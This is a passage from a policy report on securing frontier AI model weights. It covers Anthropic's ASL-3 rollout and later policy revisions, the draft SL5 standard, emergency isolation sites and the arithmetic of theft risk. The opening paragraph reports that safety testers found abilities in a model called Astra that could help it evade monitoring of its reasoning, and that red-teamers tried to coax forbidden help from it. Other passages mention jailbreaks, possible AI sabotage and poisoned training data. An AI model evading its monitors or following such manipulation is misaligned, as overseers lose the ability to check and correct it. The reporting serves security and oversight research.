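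The outside tests in the system card covered other matters. Irregular measured hacking ability, and other testers tried to talk the model into giving forbidden help. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether people can follow Astra's reasoning well enough to monitor it, and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. In one test, Astra followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time, did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and drew no conclusion about whether the monitors would catch Astra in practice.

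## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards: raising security before the need was proven

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with new, stronger security protections while it was still testing whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. The company had prepared the protections in advance.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is one of the levels of protection in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires a higher level when a model reaches a set threshold of ability. ASL-3 has one standard against misuse by customers and another against theft of the weights. Anthropic's levels are a separate scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5, despite the similar names.

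### Acting before the tests were finished

A model reaches the threshold that mattered for Opus 4 if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the upgrade to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That model was well below the threshold but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected a successor to come close, so it decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 protection even if nobody had shown that the model needed it. The company also expected to find faults in the new protections and wanted to start fixing them early.

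Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, required the company to treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it.

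This rule removes the time a developer would otherwise spend proving the danger, which could be the longest part of the exposure window. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that an extensive laboratory trial had left the level of risk unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end, so a developer that waited for proof might never upgrade in time.

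The rule still depends on tests to identify which models can safely stay at the lower level. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with Opus 4, did not come near the threshold. If the tests were wrong about Sonnet 4, its weights were underprotected from the day it was released.

### Which thieves ASL-3 covers

Anthropic meets the security standard if it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy lists the attackers the standard covers.

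| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorists | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Employees working for a state |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

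Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of ASL-3 because it expected a model at this level to add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning suits a threshold about amateurs and weapons, but it is weaker for a model that an intelligence service might want for hacking or research. After a jump in those capabilities, the attackers ASL-3 excludes would be the ones most interested in the weights.

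The standard is also weaker than RAND's SL3 against insiders. RAND's matching class of attacker, OC3, includes an employee with real access, but the only employees ASL-3 covers are those without access to the systems that process the weights.

### What Anthropic built

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, explain why they need it, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account would therefore still need a colleague's approval. The colleague can also refuse a dishonest employee, although Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 will stop attackers who can make such requests.

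Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these egress limits "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other security measures. It expected them to become strict enough over time that it would be very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed, but did not claim they were that strict yet. The work helped immediately because engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which made intruders easier to detect. The limits also prepare Anthropic in case it has to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

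Other controls block unapproved software on company computers and require extra review of changes to important code. Claude helps with the routine reviews so engineers don't lose too much time. Many of the controls were already common at security-conscious companies, so Anthropic could follow established methods for much of the upgrade.

### How long the preparation took

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
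| July 2023 | Anthropic discusses two-person approval in a public post |
| September 2023 | The first version of the policy defines ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes its planned security controls, many of them already in place |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes out, and Anthropic then decides to use ASL-3 for its next leading model |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers |
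| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 and releases Opus 4 |

Anthropic has not said when its engineers began the work, so the upgrade latency depends on where one starts counting. Activation came at most three months after the decision, but 20 months after Anthropic first defined ASL-3. Many of the controls existed before the decision, so the 20-month figure is the better guide for a developer that has prepared nothing.

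Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its policy includes an October 2024 list of security measures. The list has two-person approval, approved-software lists and decoys such as fake model weights, but not egress limits. Anthropic may have added egress limits later or chosen not to list them publicly, but they were also among the least finished parts of the upgrade when Opus 4 came out.

Several other parts also needed more work. After activation, Anthropic was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It had 5.2% of its staff in security and related jobs, just inside the 5% to 10% it had expected to need. Outside auditors had examined an early design, but the standard required only plans for future audits of the security programme. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard,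 so the claim that ASL-3 was ready on time is Anthropic's own.

If that claim is right, a developer can have a modest upgrade ready when a model needs it. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. But ASL-3 consists mostly of software, procedures and staff, and it isn't meant to stop states that target the company. SL4 adds protections in hardware, and SL5 can require new buildings, so the 20 months for ASL-3 can't be used to estimate how long either would take.

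### The fallback if ASL-3 had not been ready

The policy also covered models that needed ASL-3 protections before those protections were finished. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures, as long as those measures gave "the same level of assurance" as the full standard. For security, the policy gave the example of storing the weights in "a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the ASL-3 Standard".

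Such a network can be ready sooner because engineers have to secure only one small system. Someone still has to build this interim measure before the emergency, or the developer will spend the first weeks of the exposure window building it. Staff must also find and delete every copy of the weights held elsewhere. While the model is isolated, researchers can do much less with it, and it probably cannot serve the public.

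If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, the policy required deletion ("we will delete model weights"). Anthropic expected this to happen rarely, if ever. Deletion would end the exposure of every copy the company could find, but it would not affect a copy that had already been stolen. It would also destroy a model that had been very expensive to train, and many people would doubt that a company would do it. Even so, the clause gave managers a strong reason to prepare the isolated network, which would cost far less than losing the model.

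Anthropic also promised not to train an equally or more capable model until the security standard was in place. This promise would protect weights that did not exist yet, as would OpenAI's later decision to hold back the training run for future versions of Astra.

The fallback had two weaknesses. First, the policy set no deadline in days for either the interim measures or the deletion. Second, the weights could stay under the old protection while Anthropic finished its tests and decided, which it aimed to do within about a month after a model became "notably more capable". A thief with access would need far less time to copy them. A model could qualify as notably more capable through a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better training methods, or through six months of accumulated improvements after training.

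The second weakness was that the promise to pause or delete was conditional even in 2025. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic has not reported using the fallback for Opus 4.

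### The change eight days before activation

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy to narrow the insider threats that ASL-3 had to protect against. Until then, the only insiders ASL-3 explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every employee working for a state, and every employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

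Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and explained it in the policy's list of changes. It thought amateurs were dangerous if large numbers of them could use a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get that access through jailbreaks, which trick the model into giving forbidden answers, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. ASL-3 also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry about these models was that one might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

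Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If it included everyone who could work with the weights directly, it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees from stealing the weights may also struggle to keep out criminals, which ASL-3 still requires. The critics also pointed out that ASL-3 has to protect every model up to the next threshold, including models far more valuable than Opus 4.

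Anthropic's argument about amateurs has another gap, because an amateur doesn't need to steal the weights if someone else steals and publishes them. One person with a copy was enough to leak LLaMA, so even a few employees could pose a large risk. A jailbreak is easier to undo than a leak, since the developer can improve its filters.

The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic had not met the earlier version of the standard and changed it to avoid breaking its own policy. The public record does not show whether they were right. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or might have concluded late in its preparations that the requirement was not worth the effort. Anthropic published the change and a comparison with the earlier text, which allowed critics to object within days.

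Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a separate complaint about ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic released Opus 4 without keeping a commitment it had made about ASL-4 in 2023. In March 2025, the company had already dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds at every upgrade. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the ASL-4 change in a document linked from its website, although the page did not highlight it.

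### Whether a movable standard is worth less

The late change to the definition of ASL-3 did not weaken the controls already in place, so the prepared upgrade protected Opus 4 about as well after 14 May 2025 as before. For example, a thief who hijacked an account would still have needed a second person's approval.

The change makes it harder to judge how fast a developer can upgrade its security. A company is more likely to finish on time if it can drop its hardest requirement in the last week. Because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before activation, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the original one in May, a few months later or at all. The NSA's leaders also had trouble judging progress after the Snowden leaks, because officials reported measures as complete that auditors later found unfinished.

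If Anthropic could never change its safety rules, it would probably write vaguer ones. It first defined ASL-3 in 2023, before it had much experience with models that might help make weapons, so it may need to correct the definition. Instead of banning late changes, it could apply them only to its next model or ask an independent body to approve them. In 2025, changes needed approval from Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that follows the company's safety decisions. This gives some protection against changes made for convenience, but the board also has an interest in releasing models on time.

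### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has revised the text several times since. The table compares the rules in force when it released Opus 4 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

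| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security for models that greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | Roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic's own security plan | Meet the required level | Keep or improve ASL-3, log all important AI development and fund ambitious security research |
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, a training pause or deletion | Delay in certain competitive situations |
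| How a developer shows it is safe | Meets a list of criteria | Makes a strong argument that the risk is low |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the old commitment as a pledge to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.4 requires a delay in two situations. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. Version 3.4 no longer includes the clause about deleting weights.

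"Highly capable" here means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A jump in hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos Preview would therefore not by itself require a delay. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, the policy has stated clearly that Anthropic may pause in other cases, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

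### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had become more interested in competition and growth than in AI safety. And the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to reach alone. As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

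The third reason is stronger for SL5 than for SL4. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, and Anthropic now recommends roughly that level to the industry, though it does not commit to reaching it alone. The company could have kept a firm commitment to SL4 and made only SL5 depend on outside help. It might still have missed the date, but outsiders would have known which standard it had failed to meet.

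Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet. For theft, the argument depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. Its extra protection achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a rival with weaker security, but it matters more when Anthropic's model is clearly the best and a thief has no substitute. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning.

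The difficulty comes in a close race, when several companies may have models worth stealing and each can point to the others as a reason not to wait. Managers are also under the most pressure then to skip slow security work, and the new policy no longer requires a delay unless every relevant competitor already has strong protections. Critics of the May 2025 change had predicted something like this, expecting Anthropic to loosen the policy if it could not meet it and to justify this by pointing to weaker precautions elsewhere.

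Later revisions also moved the thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test for automated research was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified this test in April and changed it again in July. The threshold is now not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. But a model that speeds up research would be just as useful to a thief, whatever else is slowing its developer.

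Anthropic now sets its security goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade its own progress. It calls these goals ambitious but not "hard commitments", and says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it. In April 2026 the company reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and set more detailed goals for them. The projects look for new ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers. They do not protect the weights yet, but they could shorten a later upgrade if they produce protections that engineers can install.

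## Security Level 5: what can be built in advance and what cannot

Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3, SL5 calls for shielded buildings and special chips, which no developer can get at short notice. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, wants to prepare these in advance so that a developer could finish the rest soon after deciding that a model needs SL5.

### The six-month goal

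The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives the goal as three to six months. Both figures are targets, with no trial or detailed schedule to support them. Engineers can use them to work out how much they have to finish beforehand.

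In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the project's first draft of a standard. It covers only requirements that take a long time to meet, and adds them to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

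The draft is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its model for internal research than from selling access to it, so it could tolerate isolation better than a company that depends on customers. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, but the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the current path SL5 will probably not arrive before automated research does, which would leave the models that most need SL5 without it at first.

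The draft sets out what a protected site needs but not the order of the work. This is a plausible division:

| Component | Needed in advance | Possible during activation | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Separate cables and encryption devices | Cutting outside connections | Whether long-distance links can withstand states |
| Weight enclaves | Devices that cap outgoing data, and software small enough to check | Moving the weights in | How low to set the cap |
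| Shielded facilities | Walls, radio shielding, filtered power | Guards and entry rules | How much shielding is enough |
| Secure accelerators | Protections designed into the chip | Installing keys, checking each machine | Whether suitable chips will arrive in time |
| Vetted staff | Screened employees and a monitoring programme | Withdrawing everyone else's access | Whether a company can detect spies without government help |
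| Supply chain | Trusted suppliers and inspected parts | Quarantine for incoming data | How to recognise data meant to corrupt a model |

### The isolated network and the weight enclaves

Under the draft, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that have to read them. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments outside the enclaves and send requests in. Machines inside an enclave run only code that the developer has tested and signed, so nobody can write a few lines of code there and try them out, which is how many researchers normally work.

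As at SL4, a physical device caps how much data can leave each enclave. The cap helps only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep the output small, such as discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answer.

Suppose a model produces a billion tokens a day, or about 4 gigabytes of text, and nine tenths of that is reasoning. If all the text has to leave the enclave, the developer might cap outgoing data at 5 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used the whole allowance could copy a one-terabyte model in 200 days. If only the answers leave, a cap of half a gigabyte is enough, and the same theft takes 2,000 days. But people who read the model's reasoning to check its behaviour would then have to do so inside the enclave, with tools already tested and signed.

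Each enclave must also fit in one building. If a transfer between buildings is larger than the cap, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives. This conflicts with how some large companies train their models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model together almost in real time. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues mention a form of reinforcement learning in which sites would swap updates on drives once a day, but they call the idea speculative. A developer that trains across several sites would have to redesign its training before activation or accept that large training runs will stop.

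The wider isolated network can span several buildings, connected by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

### Buildings and chips

The draft takes its building requirements from the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, generally without windows. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power filters prevent eavesdroppers from using the computers' electricity draw to work out what they are doing. Racks that hold the weights get their own shielding, which cuts the power of escaping signals to one ten-billionth, though Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a site needs that much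 shielding.

A company can hire guards and install alarms fairly late, but putting a continuous metal shell around thousands of running machines is much harder, so the draft calls for shielding in the original design wherever possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes studying which existing government and commercial sites could be converted. Companies are building many data centres now, and IAPS warns that these are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that ordinary data centre standards rarely require enough protection against escaping signals. If a company finishes a site without shielding, it may later have to convert the site or avoid using it for its most valuable models.

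Chips require even more advance planning. SL5 requires accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, to hide the decrypted weights from the rest of the computer, encrypt the data they send each other and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and manufacturers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

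A chip maker must include such features before the final design goes to the factory. If it took three years to get from request to finished chips, a request made when the draft came out in March 2026 would produce chips in March 2029, late in the task force's window. A developer that made its request after a capability jump would still be waiting for chips long after its other protections were ready.

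Signed code can also leak weights. An intruder who controls the host computer might run approved operations in an order that copies secrets out, even though each operation is harmless by itself. To prevent this, the chip can check the order of operations, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the developer can allow only a few larger operations that engineers have shown to be safe in any combination. The second approach complicates the developer's software but doesn't depend on the chip maker, so a developer could start on it today.

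### Staff and suppliers

The draft sorts employees into five levels by what they can access. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. A site with ten of these two-person posts would need more than 80 employees to staff them.

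Repair technicians without top clearance need an escort for every visit. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so these visits would be frequent. If a developer activated SL5 with too few vetted employees, broken machines would go unrepaired and managers would be tempted to relax the rule, as happened with two-person access at the NSA.

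To vet its staff, a company would use a private version of the disclosure form that US officials fill in for a security clearance, with interviews for the top two levels. It could search only records that private employers may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a nation-state and suggest that companies may need government help, perhaps through new laws. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and whether employers can monitor staff closely enough in US states such as California.

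New employees could get provisional access, under extra controls, before their vetting is finished. This would speed up activation but weaken protection just when the model had become valuable. Vetting employees in advance avoids this problem but has a continuing cost, because the top level of vetting requires new screening every 13 months even if no one ever activates SL5.

A developer also has to choose suppliers carefully and inspect equipment before knowing which model the equipment will run. Someone who tampers with a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses later protections, and moving the chip into a shielded building would not remove it.

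The draft also treats incoming data as a supply risk, because an attacker can hide material in it that corrupts a model or takes control of it. A developer could set up a quarantine for new data fairly quickly. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and one company may not be able to solve that research problem, however much it prepares.

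### Standards for lower levels of security

The SL5 draft is version 0.1, and the standards for less demanding security are unfinished too. Guo and Tomlinson's study, NIST SP 800-239, is a first public draft, open for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. The study analyses threats and makes basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project, so most of the long-lead items are outside its scope.

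RAND is working on a standard for SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to speak about it at a workshop held by NIST (2026), in the same session as Thiergart's talk on SL5. An SL3 standard could be useful sooner than either of the other standards, because outsiders estimate that leading companies are at about SL3 but have no shared test to confirm it.

Guo and Tomlinson observe that AI data centres still lack their own established security standards. A company that starts an SL5 building now risks finding that the final rules require something different, but waiting for the rules would delay construction and chip design. The company could reduce the risk by starting with work that any version of the rules is likely to require, such as vetting staff and listing every copy of the weights.

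### How long the whole upgrade would take

Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from a few months to years, but they start from different points.

| Source | Estimate | Starting point | How they arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Slow parts already in place | Target for the project |
| Workshop poll reported by Dean | More than 6 months | Unclear | Anonymous answers from security professionals |
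| Dean | About 12 months | SL3 | Forecast for a scenario set in 2027 |
| RAND | Years for some measures | Industry practice in 2024 | Interviews and workshops with experts |
| Nevo | "Years away" | Security when he wrote | His own judgement |

The shortest and longest estimates are compatible. If the task force meets its goal, it will have spent roughly three to five years on preparation, and a developer will then need up to six months for activation. A developer that skipped the preparation would need most of the time for both stages. This is why RAND called in 2024 for investment "starting today". A company would have to begin the slowest SL5 work while still finishing SL3.

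Nevo's estimate adds little independent support to RAND's, because he was the RAND study's first author. But both estimates are based on consultation with many people who defend or attack such systems.

Dean's 12 months depend on conditions that do not exist yet. In his scenario, the US government makes the upgrade a top priority, and AI systems are already better than people at hacking. The government steps in to help only after China steals the leading American model in early 2027, a theft it discovers within a month. China finishes its own upgrade a few months before the United States, partly because it has gathered its AI work in one place while American data centres are scattered. An American company could gain the same advantage by keeping its most sensitive models at a few sites.

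The workshop polls are the closest thing to an outside check on the six-month goal. Participants largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that this would take more than six months even with top-priority help. Their answer contradicts the task force only if they were imagining a company with buildings and chips ready, rather than one that had prepared nothing. Another poll found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030, possibly before SL5 is available.

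### Emergency facilities for models that already exist

A developer can protect some of its work before the rest. Nevo proposes that the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy build, fund or direct small pilot sites that can run finished models but cannot carry out pretraining, the longest and most demanding stage of training. Engineers would use the sites to test SL5 technology and train staff before the government built full-scale facilities, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The pilot sites would also serve as "emergency" facilities for models found to need protection after they have been trained.

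A small site is enough for this because running a finished model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training one. A finished model also needs to change less often, so engineers can freeze the software and check it thoroughly. RAND took the same approach in its 2026 design for SL5 buildings and concluded that companies could build them with proven technology. It recommended detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so a developer with an urgent problem cannot simply order such a building.

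Nevo's sites would also do sensitive work for government customers. Emergency use would compete with that work for machines unless the operator kept some capacity free or agreed in advance which customers would give up machines.

### A move into an emergency facility

Suppose a developer has prepared an emergency site with room for a one-terabyte model, and tests show that the model is far better at hacking than the developer expected. Managers stop every job that uses the model and withdraw access to the weights. Two employees copy the weights to an encrypted drive, which takes less than half an hour on a fast connection, and carry the drive to the site. Technicians there check that the file is complete, load it and run a set of known questions to make sure the model works as before.

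The transfer could take a day, but preparing the software could take much longer, because the model has to run on the site's machines with code that someone has already checked. A developer that had adapted its software in advance might get answers from the model within a few days, while one that started adapting it after the tests might need weeks.

Much of the usual work would stop or slow down:

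| Work | At the emergency site |
|---|---|
| Answering requests from a few approved users | Continues |
| Tests with software checked in advance | Continue |
| Tests that need new software | Wait until someone has checked it |
| Public service | Stops |
| Training a successor from these weights | Stops |

The delay to new tests is a problem because the developer has just learned that it misjudged the model, and its researchers will want to examine the model's internals and run experiments nobody planned. Isolating the weights to protect them therefore makes it harder to find out how dangerous the model is. A developer could reduce this problem by having a broad set of research tools checked before any emergency.

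The move protects the model only once the developer has dealt with the copies left behind. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every checkpoint from training is "a portable copy of the model". Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. There may also be modified versions, and cloud companies may hold copies. Guo and Tomlinson warn that parts of the data can stay in an accelerator's memory after a job ends if nobody clears it.

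Finding every copy could take weeks, and missing a single laptop would leave the model exposed. If the developer has encrypted every stored copy and kept the keys in protected hardware, it can instead destroy the keys, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. It would first need at least two working copies at the secure site, in case one failed. This works only if the developer encrypted its checkpoints from the first day of training, and it doesn't affect any copy that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere.

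The knowledge used to build the model also stays outside. RAND describes this knowledge as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. Securing the weights would still keep the model from anyone without the resources to train a similar one.

### Whether six months is fast enough

In the earlier invented example, the developer decided on an upgrade on day 21 and an outside attacker finished copying the weights on day 101. A six-month activation would end on about day 204, more than three months too late. An activation that met the three-month version of the goal would end on about day 112, also too late. An emergency move that took 60 days, including the search for old copies, would finish on day 81 and prevent the theft.

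Activation takes months, so a developer needs an interim measure, and the cap on outgoing data is a good candidate. At 5 gigabytes a day, as in the enclave example, the cap would delay a thief slightly longer than activation takes, if it were in place before the emergency. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably install the devices that enforce the cap years before building anything with shielded walls.

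The need for speed is also a reason to rehearse. Staff who have never moved a model into the emergency site are likely to discover during a real emergency that a program needs the internet, or that nobody present is authorised to approve a transfer. A developer could practise with an older model of little value, time each step, then search for copies it missed. Nevo also proposes that US government hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using realistic methods and insiders' passwords. These tests would show both whether the protections work and how quickly staff can switch them on.

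A rehearsal interrupts research, so managers may keep postponing it. The 2015 federal sprint suggests an alternative, because it relied on cards that employees already carried. If some researchers used a weight enclave for ordinary work every week, the developer would find many of the problems without a rehearsal.

### Whether a developer would choose to activate it

Nevo argues that preparing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use all of them immediately. That makes the preparation easier to accept, but it postpones the hard decision of whether to activate them. Activating them would end ordinary interactive coding on machines that hold the weights, might halt training across several sites, and would remove the model from public use.

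Nevo recognises that companies have reasons to limit their security spending, because a company that spends heavily when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage, and because it bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its systems. Under the draft standard, each developer also decides which of its models are capable enough to require SL5, so it could avoid the restrictions by setting the threshold slightly above its newest model's capabilities.

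The draft makes activation less disruptive by allowing researchers to keep testing unreviewed code, and AI agents to run experiments, in closed environments outside the enclaves. If automated research becomes as valuable as the task force expects, a company could end public access to one model and still earn a great deal from it. A company that relies on subscriptions would find this much harder, and might leave a fully prepared site unused.

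Unused sites also go out of date. A building designed for 2028 chips may lack the power or cooling for 2031 chips, and a later model may not fit on its machines. The developer has to keep spending on equipment, vetting and practice for an emergency that may never come, and such budgets are easy to cut after a few years without one.

### How far AI could shorten the work

AI is likely to help most with software. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, far more than people could check by hand. He wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to extend a programme that translates code from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. He also wants better tools for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Both involve much careful, repetitive work that a capable model could speed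 up.

Mozilla's work with Claude Mythos Preview shows that AI can already help defenders find weaknesses in large programs. A weight enclave should be easier to secure than a browser because it contains only the software it needs. A developer could also harden its own systems with the model that caused the alarm, provided that it ran the model under tight control.

Someone still has to check the results. Rewritten code can contain new mistakes, and a program can pass its proof and still be unsafe if the specification is faulty. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers may plant text designed to mislead AI systems that review or harden code. A developer that does not fully trust the model needs a second way to check its work, which reduces the time saved.

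Dean describes a less direct benefit. In his scenario, automated research lets the leading American company cut the number of employees who can see its latest research secrets from about 2,000 to 200, and then to about 100. A company would have fewer people to vet and watch, though each would be a more valuable target for a spy.

AI can speed up construction and manufacturing much less than software work. It can help design a building or a chip, but crews still have to construct the building, and IAPS lists energy and permits among the constraints on new data centres. Suppose a developer needs 24 months to build a site, 12 months to harden its software at the same time, and six months to test everything together. The upgrade takes 30 months. If AI cuts the software work to three months, the upgrade still takes 30, because the site still takes 24 months to build. If the site already exists,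 the same help cuts the upgrade from 18 months to nine. A developer therefore gains more from having the building and chips ready as AI gets better at securing software.

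## How the gap changes the default level of security

A developer has to choose how well to protect a model before it knows what the model can do. If it chooses a low default level of security, it relies on upgrading quickly after a capability jump. Simple arithmetic shows when that is reasonable and when a higher default, an upgrade prepared in advance or a pause would be better.

### Security measured in time

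In *Time-based security explained*, Winn Schwartau (1998) proposed judging defences by how long they last. Under his rule, P > D + R, a system is secure if its protection (P) lasts longer than the owner needs to detect an attack (D) and react to it (R).

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. Sensors detect the break within a second and the police arrive in about two minutes, which gives the thieves 121 seconds. The owner can estimate how much they could take in that time.

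Weights on a fast connection fail this test because a thief can copy a terabyte in minutes. Reaction time also includes reaching someone who can act, which Schwartau says can take as long as 64 hours (5 pm on Friday to 9 am on Monday). Even with a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 22 hours.

After a capability jump, the developer has to detect the model's new value as well as any attack. D becomes the time to discover the jump, and R the time to decide on and finish the upgrade. In the invented example from the start of the report, D + R was 111 days, while P was only 101.

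The rule requires a value for P, but Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure it for a computer network, so he sets it to zero to be safe. An AI developer that did the same would have to treat any delay as too long, and so couldn't use the rule to choose between a one-month delay and a 12-month delay. It can compare the two if it treats theft as a matter of chance.

### A simple model of the exposure window

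The model below is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. It assumes that thieves succeed at a constant monthly rate, r, until an upgrade that takes U months stops them completely. The chance that the weights are not stolen before the upgrade works is e^(−rU), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of theft is 1 − e^(−rU). The chance of getting through any given month without a theft is about 90% at r = 0.1 and about 37% at r = 1.

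| Upgrade latency | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 months | 6% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 month | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Halving a long upgrade delay may barely reduce the chance of theft. At r = 1, theft takes one month on average and is almost certain within six months, so cutting an upgrade from 12 months to six makes little difference. By contrast, cutting a one-month upgrade to two weeks lowers the chance of theft from 63% to 39%.

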